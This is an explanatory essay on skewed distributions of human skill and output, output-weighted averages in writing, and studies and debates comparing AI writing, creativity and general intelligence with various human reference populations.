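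The rows are not fully comparable because their populations differ. The bestseller row leaves out authors who spent less than six weeks on the list, and the great majority of novelists never appear on it. If the row included all novelists, the median would be zero. The median is also zero for start-ups more generally, since about three quarters of founders end up with nothing. Narrowing the population to an elite can also make the tail heavier. The richest 1% of American households held 34% of the country's wealth in 2010, but among Americans worth more than $600 million in 2003, the richest 1% held 68% of the group's wealth.

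### Scientists with the same resources

Some scientists publish more simply because they have more money and time. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) tried to allow for this by surveying 4,003 professors at large American research institutions. For example, they asked professors for the lowest salary they would accept in return for an extra $250,000 of guaranteed research funding over five years. Someone who is good at turning money into knowledge should be willing to give up more pay. They combined the answers with each professor's actual funding and hours to estimate a personal productivity factor. In their model, a professor's output is this factor multiplied by a quantity that depends on funding and research time.

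Within broad fields, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. With finer controls for field and professors' circumstances, the ratio was about 29. If productivity is lognormally distributed, a ratio of 29 means σ is about 1.3, the mean is 2.4 times the median, and 74% of professors are below the mean.

These very large differences may be overestimates. The offers were hypothetical, and the answers reflect what professors believe about their own productivity. Only about 3% of those invited completed the survey, although respondents looked similar to non-respondents in their grants and publications. Bertolotti and colleagues treat the results as a plausible upper bound. Even after adjusting for resources, the estimates don't separate a professor's own ability from advantages built up over a career, such as a good laboratory or a well-known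 name.

### Why output is more skewed than ability

One reason is that output depends on several factors multiplied together, as Shockley argued about scientific productivity. Daniel and Todd describe a model by Sinatra and colleagues (2016), fitted to 2,887 physicists with long careers, in which a paper's citations equal its author's ability factor times a luck factor. A physicist's total citations therefore depend on ability, luck and the number of papers. The 99th percentile is 2.9 times the median for ability, 3.8 times for number of papers and 7.5 times for total citations. The ratio of mean to median also rises, from about 1.1 for ability and 1.2 for papers to 1.5 for citations.

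"Ability" in this model covers anything that keeps a scientist's papers above or below the average, including reputation. Even so, the physicist at the 90th percentile has only about three times the ability factor of the one at the 10th, compared with the 29-fold ratio among American professors. The physicists had all published regularly for at least 20 years, which excludes many less productive people, and citations per paper are a narrower measure than overall productivity.

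Factors can also multiply when a test score contributes to output. Among contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad, each extra point is associated with about 4.5% more citations later, according to a study that Daniel and Todd cite. If the percentages compound, 20 extra points are associated with about 2.4 times as many citations. A roughly even spread of scores would then correspond to a skewed spread of citations.

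Early success can also bring more success. Aguinis and colleagues give the example of a wide receiver in American football. Once he has caught a few passes, the quarterback throws to him more often, and his totals rise even if he gets no faster. This effect can be large, as a simple model shows. Suppose two equally good illustrators have had one commission each, and each of the next 100 clients picks between them with probabilities equal to their shares of all commissions so far. There is about an even chance that one of them ends up with at least three times as many commissions as the other. If the clients chose by tossing a coin instead, the chance would be less than one in a million.

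Aguinis and colleagues looked for signs of this process across 229 datasets. Star performers were more common where extra output takes less effort than earlier output did. For example, a travel agent with regular customers can keep adding bookings with little extra effort. Stars were also more common where a few people can monopolise the opportunities and where workers have more autonomy. They were less common where the job limits output, as on an assembly line, where a worker can't go faster than the line. These are correlations across occupations, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

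Markets can widen the gap further when one person's work can serve everybody. The best dentist in the country can treat only so many patients, so the rest go to other dentists, but a publisher can print a copy of the best thriller for every reader who wants one. If most readers agree on which book is slightly better, that book gets most of the sales. Sales can then differ a hundredfold between books of nearly the same quality.

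Luck also adds skew, especially when what is counted is rare, as with the single prize for the ten writers. It tends to average out over many attempts. In the physicists' careers, luck accounts for most of the variation in citations between single papers, but much less of the variation between whole careers. A count over a short period therefore exaggerates how much people differ in skill.

### Bell curves that come from the scoring

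Intelligence test scores follow a bell curve because test publishers build that shape into them, so the scores are not evidence that mental ability itself follows one. Publishers usually give the test to a large sample of people, rank them by the number of correct answers, and convert each rank into the matching point on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who beats 84% of the sample gets 115 and someone who beats 98% gets about 130, whatever their raw scores. If the questions were much harder or easier, the distribution of raw scores would have a different shape, but the published scores would still follow a bell curve.

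An IQ score is in effect a percentile. If an AI system gets an IQ of 120, it has done better than about 91% of the people in the reference sample on that test. But the score can't show how much better the system is in practice, or whether the best people are twice or a hundred times as good as the typical person at solving real problems.

Ratings at work often have the same defect. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings, because employers commonly tell supervisors to spread their ratings along a bell curve and treat a different pattern as a sign of bias. Some researchers also remove or trim the figures of an employee who sells far more than the rest. Random error can have a similar effect. Marritt simulated a firm over five years of hiring, dismissals and resignations, with rating errors almost as large as the real differences between people. Selection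 had made the workforce's true distribution visibly lopsided, but the errors made the distribution of ratings close to a bell curve.

A narrow scale also limits how long the tail of the measured distribution can be. Daniel and Todd note that IMDb users rate films from 1 to 10, so no film can get more than ten times the rating of another. Box-office takings for the same films have no such limit. Many studies of AI writing ask readers for ratings on similar scales, so they can't show whether the best human writers are slightly or enormously better than the rest.

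### A procedure for a new skill

Someone who wants to know how a skill is distributed, and has results for individual people, can go through the following steps:

1. State the measure, with its unit and period, and whether it captures ability or output. Where possible, use a rate as well as a total, such as points per minute alongside career points. If the rate is much less skewed, opportunity probably explains a good part of the total.
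2. Decide on the population and include everyone in it, even people who score zero. Report the percentage at zero separately, because the other figures can change a great deal depending on whether these people count.
3. Plot the scores above zero on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. A symmetrical hump suggests a lognormal distribution. Then plot the share of people above each value, with both axes logarithmic. A straight line suggests a power law, and a line that bends downwards suggests a lighter tail.
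4. Report the shares of the total that the top 1% and the top 10% produce. This takes a fairly large sample, since the top 1% of 100 people is one person.
5. Divide the mean by the median, and give the percentage of people below the mean. If the median is zero, say so and leave out the ratio.
6. If possible, check whether the same people come out on top in a second period. If they mostly don't, much of the spread is luck.

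For example, O'Boyle and Aguinis measured researchers' output by the number of articles they published in top journals over nine and a half years, and included only people with at least one. The percentage with none is unknown. Among those included, the mean is 1.9 times the median, 66% are below the mean, and the top 1% produced 10% of the articles. If two thirds of all researchers had no such article, the top 1% of all researchers would be the top 3% of those with at least one, and their share would be higher than 10%.

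A few percentiles are enough to estimate the shape of the tail when there is no full plot. About 16% of the researchers had more than roughly 3 articles, 2.3% had more than 8 and 0.14% had more than 26. Going from 3 to 8 articles cuts the share of people to about a seventh, which corresponds to a power law with an α of about 2. Going from 8 to 26 cuts it to about a sixteenth, for an α of about 2.4. On a log-log plot, the line would therefore bend down only slightly. If the tail were exponential, going from 8 to 26 would have cut the share to less than a thousandth.

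Some of this heavy tail comes from pooling 54 fields. Physicists averaged 1.2 articles and astronomers 3.1, so a typical astronomer would look unusually productive among physicists. Anyone comparing an AI system with physicists should repeat the steps with physicists only.

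## Why the average text does not come from the average writer

Finding a typical person requires counting everyone once. But people usually form their idea of "average writing" from the texts they come across, where a prolific author is far more likely to appear than someone who hardly writes. Their idea is therefore closer to an output-weighted average, in which each person counts in proportion to how much they write. This average can describe a very different writer from the mean or the median over people.

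### Picking a word instead of a person

If you draw one of the ten writers by lot, each has the same chance. If you draw one of their 200 thousand words, there is a 75% chance that it belongs to the most prolific writer, and no chance that it belongs to either of the two who wrote nothing. Let X be a person's output and E an average over people. Since the chance of drawing someone's word is proportional to X, the writer of a randomly drawn word produces on average

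E[X²] / E[X] = mean × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The two sides are equal because the average of the squares is the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation.

For the ten writers, the squares of the monthly outputs, measured in thousands of words, add up to 23,512. Dividing by the total output of 200 gives an average over words of about 118 thousand words a month. The mean over writers is 20 thousand and the median is 2.5 thousand, so the average over words is about 47 times the output of the median writer.

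The same thing happens with class sizes. If a school has one class of 10 and one of 40, the average class has 25 pupils. But most pupils are in the big class, so if you ask every pupil how large their class is, the answers average 34.

For a lognormal distribution, 1 + CV² equals exp(σ²). If we rank all the words by how much their writers produce, the writer of the median word is σ standard deviations above the median person on the logarithmic scale.

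| σ | Output of the median word's writer ÷ median person's output | Percentile of that writer among people | Share of all words from the less productive half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 69th | 31% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 84th | 16% |
| 1.5 | 9.5 | 93rd | 7% |
| 2 | 55 | 98th | 2% |

At σ = 2, about 2% of people write half of all the words, and the less productive half of the population writes almost none. A sample of text from such a population is very weak evidence of how its typical member writes.

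The average also depends on the unit being counted. An average over texts counts a tweet and a novel equally, while an average over words counts the novel once for each of its tens of thousands of words. An average over what people read counts a text once for every reader, so it favours the texts that editors and ranking algorithms pick.

### How concentrated writing is

On social networks, a small minority writes most of the text. *Sizing Up Twitter Users* (Pew Research Center, 2019) found that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. The median user tweeted twice a month, while the median user in the top tenth tweeted 138 times. If the top tenth's mean was at least as high as its median, the mean for all users was at least 17 tweets a month, more than eight times the overall median.

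Those figures cover only people with an account, and about 22% of American adults used Twitter at the time. Among all adults, the median number of tweets was therefore zero, and roughly 2% of adults wrote 80% of the tweets.

Wikipedia's authorship is more concentrated. *Structural Differentiation in Social Media* (Matei and Britt, 2017) reports that about 1% of Wikipedia's editors produced 77% of its content during its first ten years. The 1% is a share of editors only, and most people who read Wikipedia have never edited it.

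Scientific papers look much more evenly spread, with the top 1% of long-career scientists writing about 4% of them, but only because the comparison is limited to people who publish regularly. Books would also be unevenly spread across adults even if every published author had written the same number, because most adults have never published one.

### Do people who write more write better?

Unequal output does not by itself make the average text better than the average person's writing. If skill had nothing to do with how much people write, the average word would come from a writer of average skill, however few people wrote most of the words. In general,

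average skill over words = average skill over people + r × CV × (standard deviation of skill)

where r is the correlation between skill and output. When output is very unequal, CV is large, and then even a weak correlation matters. For the ten writers CV is 2.2. A correlation of only 0.2 would put the average word's writer 0.44 standard deviations above the average person, or at about the 67th percentile on a bell curve.

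There is little direct evidence on r for the general population. Among people who already do creative work for a living, it may be close to zero. According to the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton's "equal-odds rule", from the 1990s, prolific creators have more successes than others because they make more attempts, and their success rate per work is no higher.

Across all adults the correlation is probably positive, because people with more education tend to have jobs that involve more writing, and they read much better. In the rich countries that the OECD covers, 61% of adults who did not finish upper secondary school score below Level 2 on its five-level literacy scale, compared with 30% of those who stopped after upper secondary or a similar qualification and 13% of those with a degree or other tertiary qualification.

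Published writers also revise their work, editors correct it, and magazines reject most submissions. A news article can therefore be better than anything its author could write in a half-hour test without help. The gap between the average published text and the typical person's writing has at least three sources: who writes, how much work goes into the text, and which texts are published.

### What surveys show about ordinary adults

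The best international data on adults concern reading. The OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills tested 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The average literacy score was 260 points, with a standard deviation of 55. National averages included 296 in Finland, 289 in Japan and 258 in the United States.

These are means, but the median is probably close to them. About 26% of adults score at Level 1 or below, according to a summary by the book site LoveReading. That is close to the 27% that a bell curve with the survey's mean and standard deviation would put below 226 points, where Level 2 starts. The same curve puts about 61% of people below 276 points, where Level 3 starts, so the typical adult is at Level 2. Adults at this level can find and understand information in a long text that contains some distractions, but would have trouble with harder material.

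Adults with a tertiary education average about 283 points, near the 66th percentile of all adults, and those who did not finish upper secondary school average about 207, near the 17th. Someone whose friends and colleagues all have degrees is likely to overestimate how well the typical person reads. OECD figures show that 18% of adults lack even basic proficiency in literacy, numeracy and problem solving alike.

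Reading scores are only a proxy for writing ability. The survey doesn't include writing an essay, and many people can follow a well-argued article that they could not have written. The scores therefore probably overstate how well the typical adult writes.

National writing tests measure the skill directly, but mostly in schoolchildren. In 2011 the National Assessment of Educational Progress tested American twelfth-graders, mostly aged 17 or 18, on writing with a computer. Only 27% reached the "Proficient" level or higher, and 21% fell below "Basic". A panel of experts set the cutoffs for these levels, so the percentages can't show how the students would rank against an AI, but they do show that most people finishing school don't produce competent, well-organised prose on an assigned topic. It is unclear how much adults' writing improves or declines after that, since some write every day at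 work and others stop.

### Does a language model write like the average of its training text?

Language models learn from the Internet, but it doesn't follow that they write like the Internet's average. That popular explanation of AI writing has several flaws. If it were right, we could judge a model's level by the quality of its training text.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of text continue. A passage that opens like a court judgment will probably continue in legal prose, and one full of spelling mistakes will probably contain more of them. Drawing words from these probabilities produces something like a random example of the kind of text the opening suggests, rather than a blend of legal prose and misspelled writing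 that is of middling quality.

A model that always picks the most probable word produces, in a sense, a consensus, and a consensus can be better than nearly everyone who contributes to it. Suppose that each of 100 writers misspells one word in 20, and that they mostly misspell different words. The most common spelling of each word will almost always be right, so a program that copies it will make fewer mistakes than any of the writers. Choosing the most common wording would also remove any striking phrase that only one of them would have thought of. The result would probably be clean, fluent and rather predictable prose, which is not how the typical person writes.

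The training text is also a poor sample of people. Those who write more make up more of it, so the concentration described above carries over. Developers also deliberately add books, which the median person has never written. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, note that Meta's first Llama model had 177 gigabytes of books in its training data, and cite a judge's finding that Anthropic obtained about seven million books from two pirate libraries.

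Developers then train the model further, usually by having people compare its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. This moves the model towards what raters like, which need not be how the median person writes. It may also make the writing less original. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites research in which such training lowered a model's "Creativity Index" by about 30%. The index measures how much of a text can't be pieced together from snippets on the web, and professional authors scored 66% higher on it than the models did. But readers don't seem to care much about what it measures. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the index and people's ratings of the creativity of short stories.

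*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) suggests a similar trade-off, in which later training makes a model's output more appropriate but less novel. This is a hypothesis to explain why smaller model families often did better than advanced ones on the paper's creativity test.

Later training can't be the whole explanation for predictable prose, though. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) gave models the first part of a story and compared their continuations with the human author's. Surprise (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives each word) was two to four times as high for the human continuations as for the model's own. If the model's stories were random draws from the human ones, the ratio would be about 1. The gap appeared in every model family tested, including versions without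 the later training. So even after only the first stage of training, a model does not produce a representative sample of human writing.

The clearest evidence against the "average of the Internet" account is that a small amount of extra training can change a model's level. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, trained writers and AI models imitated well-known authors. Expert judges initially preferred the human passage in 82.7% of comparisons, but they preferred the AI's in 62% once it had trained on the author's complete works, even though its general training text had hardly changed. The median cost of this extra training was $81 per author, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

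### A word test with 100,000 people

Training text can't show how a model compares with people, so researchers have to test both. In the largest such comparison, published by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues in January 2026, GPT-4's mean score at naming ten unrelated words was higher than the mean of 100,000 people. Several details affect how this result can be applied to the typical person.

The program that scores the test takes the first seven valid words on a list and measures how far apart each pair is in meaning, based on which words tend to occur together in a large body of text. "Cat", for instance, is closer to "dog" than to "thimble". The score is the average distance multiplied by 100, and is usually between 50 and 100.

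The researchers drew the 100,000 people from a larger study, with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from each of five age groups. About 80% lived in the United States and the rest in four other English-speaking countries. But they had all chosen to take the test after hearing about it through news articles, social media or friends. People who volunteer for a creativity test may well be better at it than average, so the median participant may not perform like the median adult.

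GPT-4's score depended on the prompt as well as the temperature. It rose when the researchers told the model to choose words with varied etymologies, a hint that the human participants didn't get. The newer and cheaper GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse than GPT-4. So no single "AI score" can be compared with the human one, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

Much of the coverage focused on the finding that the more creative half of the participants did better than every model. The study compared means, and GPT-4 at its best scored below the top half's mean but above 72% of people. The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds* reported that the top half "scored higher than all AI models tested", which sounds as if each of those 50,000 people had beaten every model.

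A later study shows how close the two results can be. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) pooled the scores of 26,585 people who had taken the same test. The mean was 80.86 and the standard deviation was 6.58. If those scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages 86.1, or 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. GPT-4's best mean in the earlier study was 85.6, half a point lower, and on this curve it beats 76% of people. The match with the measured 72% is only approximate because the two studies used different samples and scored the lists slightly differently.

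The University of Toronto added that the gap widened among the top 25% of people and widened further among the top 10%. This happens with any spread of scores, because a group's mean rises as you restrict it to higher scorers. On a bell curve, the mean of the top quarter is at about the 90th percentile and the mean of the top tenth is at about the 96th. The gap would also widen if you compared the same groups with a person at the 72nd percentile, so the widening isn't evidence about AI in particular.

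The 72% also comes from comparing GPT-4's average over many runs with the scores of people who took the test once. A single run would probably beat a randomly chosen person slightly less often, because GPT-4's scores vary from run to run.

Naming unrelated words is very different from writing. The study's writing tasks, which included haiku, film synopses and stories of up to 200 words, come closer, but programs scored them instead of human judges, and such scores can be high for the wrong reasons. A haiku is traditionally about nature, and the human haiku strayed further from that theme than the AI ones did, except for those generated at a high temperature. The researchers suggest that this may be why the human haiku scored higher, in which case people did better partly by breaking the rules of the form.

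Zhuo and colleagues ran the word test 700 times on each of 35 models, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to score higher, but the gains shrank with size, and a plot-summary task showed the same pattern. Progress on the word test is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a model has improved at other things.

### Blind comparisons with lay and professional writers

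Studies in which people judge human and AI texts without knowing which is which come closer to testing the claim "this AI writes better than the average person". Their results depend on who wrote the human texts and who the judges were.

For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recruited ordinary people both to write short stories and to rate them. The writers were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Six of them worked in turn on each story, planning, drafting, reviewing and revising it. In the AI version, six separate copies of GPT-4 Turbo did the same jobs. Other Prolific participants rated the stories for creativity on a seven-point scale. The AI stories averaged 5.10, compared with 4.35 for the human ones.

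Those are means, but the study's confidence interval allows a rough estimate of the percentile. The 95% interval for the human average is 4.09 to 4.62, based on 29 groups of writers, which implies that the groups' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.7. If those averages follow a bell curve, the AI's mean would be higher than about 85% of them. Each group pooled the work of several people, so the figure for individuals could be different. The estimate still suggests that lay readers already rated a 2023 model well above the typical participant.

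The human stories were far more varied. On a measure of how much stories written from the same prompt differ in meaning, the human stories scored 0.53 and the AI stories 0.19. Two AI stories from separate groups had the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as a replacement for his lost daughter. PsyPost describes a study of 102 people and 22 models that also found the models' answers to creativity tasks unusually alike. A reader may reasonably think one AI story is better than most people's but lose interest after reading fifty.

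Newer models did about as well as people who write as a hobby. Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories at random from a Reddit forum where users write fiction from prompts, and had five models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, write 100 more. Human raters gave the AI stories 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and the human ones 3.16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 11 qualities rated, only authenticity and elaboration differed clearly, both in the AI's favour. Because the researchers sampled stories rather than writers, someone who posted every week had more chances to be included than someone who posted once. The result therefore describes the forum's average story, and the forum's average member may write better or worse than that.

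Comparisons with professionals give less consistent results, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of judges. Marco and colleagues list six earlier studies. AI came out ahead in both studies judged by ordinary readers, once against average writers and once against leading ones, but lost to professional writers in both studies judged by literary experts. We can't fully separate the effect of expert judges from that of professional opponents from this list alone.

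In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, 131 lay judges compared the same passages as the experts and, unlike them, preferred the AI even when it had only a prompt. The lay judges mostly cited how well a passage flowed and how easy it was to follow, while the experts cited narrative voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. Neither group is wrong about its own preferences, so a claim that AI "writes better than professionals" is incomplete without specifying for which readers. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

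Large public quizzes have mostly favoured AI too, though their designs were weaker. In March 2026 the New York Times invited readers to choose between pairs of passages in five genres. SmarterX, an AI research and education company, reports that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI, Claude, picked the human passages and then wrote its own version of each, so it selected the writing it would be compared with and could build on it. The newsletter *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* calls the quiz "a deeply defective experiment", but its author doubts that anyone would deny the general conclusion that most people prefer well-prompted AI prose.

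In fantasy author Mark Lawrence's blind vote, which also favored the AI, ChatGPT 5 competed against Lawrence and three other established authors, according to *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. Each story was about 350 words long. Lawrence is known for his novels, one of which has sold over a million copies, and a story that short doesn't test most of what a novelist has to be good at, such as sustaining a plot for 400 pages.

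Some researchers use an AI judge to save money, but that choice can determine the result. When Tutone and colleagues gave their 200 stories to an AI judge, it gave every AI story full marks for creativity. It scored the human stories lower on all 11 qualities, although human readers had found the two sets nearly equal.

Automatic measures can rank the same groups of writers in opposite orders. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) compared stories from the New Yorker, two groups of amateurs and leading AI models. On EQ-Bench, a public test with a scoring rubric, the AI stories scored 81 to 84 and the human collections, including the New Yorker's, scored 44 to 78. On a measure of narrative tension, which rewards stories whose endings stay hard to predict, the New Yorker stories scored 0.765, the AI stories scored 0.63, and both amateur groups fell in between.

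## How to choose the people an AI is compared with

The writing studies above compared AI systems with paid research participants, hobbyists and established novelists, and the results depended a good deal on which group they used. The choice of reference population, the group of people to which "average" refers, can move the median further than any choice of formula.

### How the median moves as the group narrows

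Imagine a town of 1,000 people. Six hundred of them don't know the rules of chess, 300 know the rules but hardly ever play, 80 play regularly and 20 belong to a chess club. The Elo scale measures playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% against them. Suppose that ratings run evenly from 400 to 1,000 among the casual players, from 1,000 to 1,600 among the regular players and from 1,600 to 2,200 among the club members. Someone in the town then switches on a program rated 1,150. (Real chess programs passed the best humans long ago.)

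| Reference population | Median player | Share of the group the program outplays |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | Cannot play | 92% |
| The 400 who know the rules | 800 | 80% |
| The 100 who play regularly or belong to the club | 1,375 | 20% |
| The 20 club members | 1,900 | 0% |

Each row gives a true answer to whether the program plays better than the average person. The program looks strong as long as the group includes people who rarely or never play.

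Languages follow a different pattern, because most speakers of a language like Georgian learned it as children. The median person in the world knows no Georgian, but if you exclude non-speakers, the median person is a fluent native speaker. To get a middling standard, you would have to count only people who learned Georgian as a foreign language, and even then the median learner might be able to order a meal but not follow a film. "Better than the average Georgian speaker" is therefore a much stronger claim than "better than the average person who has studied Georgian".

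### Everyone alive

The best argument for comparing AI with everyone alive is that researchers can't choose this group for convenience. Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use people who are easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. The main objection is that "everyone" includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that this standard may be easier for an AI to meet than one based on healthy, educated people.

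Since nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, Romero and colleagues extrapolated from existing tests. They took questions from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and the public-domain reasoning test ICAR. They gave a language model each question, its answer, the share of test-takers who had answered correctly and a description of those test-takers. They then asked what percentage of all people alive would answer correctly under similar exam conditions, and told the model to allow for factors such as age, access to education, forgetting after school and cognitive decline.

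In one PISA question, for example, students have to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his pace, 0.80 metres, and a formula linking pace length to steps per minute. Only 19% of the 15-year-olds tested got it right. The model has to estimate how toddlers, pensioners and farmers who left school at ten would do.

The researchers then turn the estimated share p into a difficulty level, −log_B(p). With a base B of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. They fitted a separate base to each kind of demand because the steps on their original difficulty scales were very unequal. One step up in "volume", which reflects how long a task takes, divides the estimated share of people who succeed by about 32, while one step up in comprehension divides it by only about 1.6.

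Since the true world figures are unknown, Romero and colleagues could only check the method on a smaller extrapolation. They told the models how well one subgroup had done, such as the women or the pupils of one country, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. The estimates were off by an average of 3–4 percentage points on ICAR and 12–16 on TIMSS.

We can check whether the language models help by comparing these errors with the errors we would get by assuming that everyone does as well as the subgroup. That assumption gives an average error of 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The models cut the error roughly in half on ICAR. On TIMSS, three of the five models did worse than the assumption, and the other two did only slightly better.

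Extrapolating to the whole world is much harder than this check. In the check, each subgroup was part of the sample whose result the model had to estimate, whereas the samples are far from typical of humanity. In the original ICAR data, the mean age was 26 and about three quarters of the participants were in the United States. The models' estimates of world success rates also varied widely. Against the same ICAR reference figures, the average error was 0.17 for DeepSeek v3.1 and 0.34 for Grok 3, so their estimates must have differed by at least 17 percentage points on average.

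The models also seem to estimate success rates much more accurately for some populations than for others. In a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates on TIMSS questions was about 0.59. In a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gets worse in a predictable way as cultural distance grows. But most people live outside the English-speaking West, so a world scale has to be accurate mainly where the models did worst. The method is also somewhat circular, because language models set the scale on which other language models will be scored. For now, I'd treat a statement like "5% of humanity could do this" as an informed guess.

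### All adults, and what people "typically" do

The best argument for comparing an AI with all adults is that most readers probably take "the average person" to mean the average adult. The main objection is that this sets a very low bar for specialised tasks, such as translating Georgian.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI, avoids this problem by restricting the tasks as well as the people. In a 2023 post quoted by the AI critic Gary Marcus, he defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly all the mental tasks that people can typically do. In the town above, a system would be judged on tasks like following a conversation or planning a trip, but not on chess, which most people there can't play.

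Legg's wording has changed slightly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he spoke of a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, "possibly more". On Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025, he defined "minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". This wording no longer includes "better than". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the next levels on Legg's scale are "full AGI" and then superintelligence. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies.

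"Typically" is still vague. It could mean what the median person can do or what most people do in an ordinary week, and these differ for tasks people can do but rarely need to. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that the definition leaves open "what tasks?" and "which people?", even though Legg co-wrote the paper.

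Marcus objected that Legg had moved the goalposts. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, using five test tasks. Ordinary untrained people could do three of them but not the other two, which were presumably writing a bug-free 10,000-line program and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Marcus says that people in the field generally found these criteria reasonable at the time, and he argues that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic. Legg argued instead that if some people now want a bar that most humans wouldn't pass, that shows how much progress AI has made.

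There was probably never a single standard for human-level AI that could later be shifted. Morris and colleagues trace the "typically do" definition to the early 2000s, but Legg is a co-author, so they are not an independent source. The calculator argument is a good reason to demand reliability from a product, but it does little to establish what counts as human-level, since a person who is bad at long multiplication doesn't lack general intelligence.

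### Does AI already meet the ordinary standard?

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (February 2026) that it does. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". No human can do every such task or avoid all errors, so they think it unfair to demand either of AI. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that leading language models have reached the first two tiers.

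This argument uses two reference populations. In the claim that nobody can do everything, "a human" means any individual. The second tier, however, consists of things most people can't do, so passing it shows that a model beats most people at some hard tasks. It doesn't show whether the model can do what nearly everyone can.

Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives examples of tasks at which he thought AI was still worse than almost all humans in early 2026. They include managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to scam you. AI has improved quickly since then, so the list may be out of date, but success on olympiad problems would not have revealed these weaknesses.

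Chen and colleagues also point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that knowing an answer came from a human is itself relevant evidence. His concern is whether the machine is intelligent at all, since a vast look-up table could in principle give the same answers. His reply also applies to comparisons of ability. We know enough about people who win olympiad medals to be almost certain that they can also plan a holiday, but a tester has to check an AI for both abilities.

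Daniel Story, another commenter, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismiss as human-centred bias the objection that some of those tasks require a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters if every healthy adult has general intelligence, because many definitions of AGI also require a level of performance that many adults would not reach.

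*AGI is Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the same month, sets a looser test. It calls the latest models "minimum viable AGI", partly because they are flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most tasks a human can. A model can attempt a task without being better than anyone at it, so this test needs no reference population. One commenter wanted a stricter version, requiring the AI to beat 50 percent of human participants on every task the testers can define. The result of that version would depend on how the testers chose the participants.

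### Educated adults and people who have the skill

*A Definition of AGI* and Burnell and colleagues both compare AI with educated adults. The best argument for this group, from Burnell and colleagues, is that real-world tasks often need knowledge that people acquire through schooling. The main objection is that being educated is weak evidence that someone has a particular skill. Most graduates can't speak Georgian, for example. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make the more general criticism that every definition of AGI depends on judgements about what is valuable and to whom. They also point out that people's abilities vary and that not everyone is good at many things.

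Morris and colleagues instead compare an AI with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English. The latest version of their framework, from September 2025, has five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
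| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A system must reach the second level on most cognitive tasks to count as "Competent AGI". In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were "competent" at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at most other tasks.

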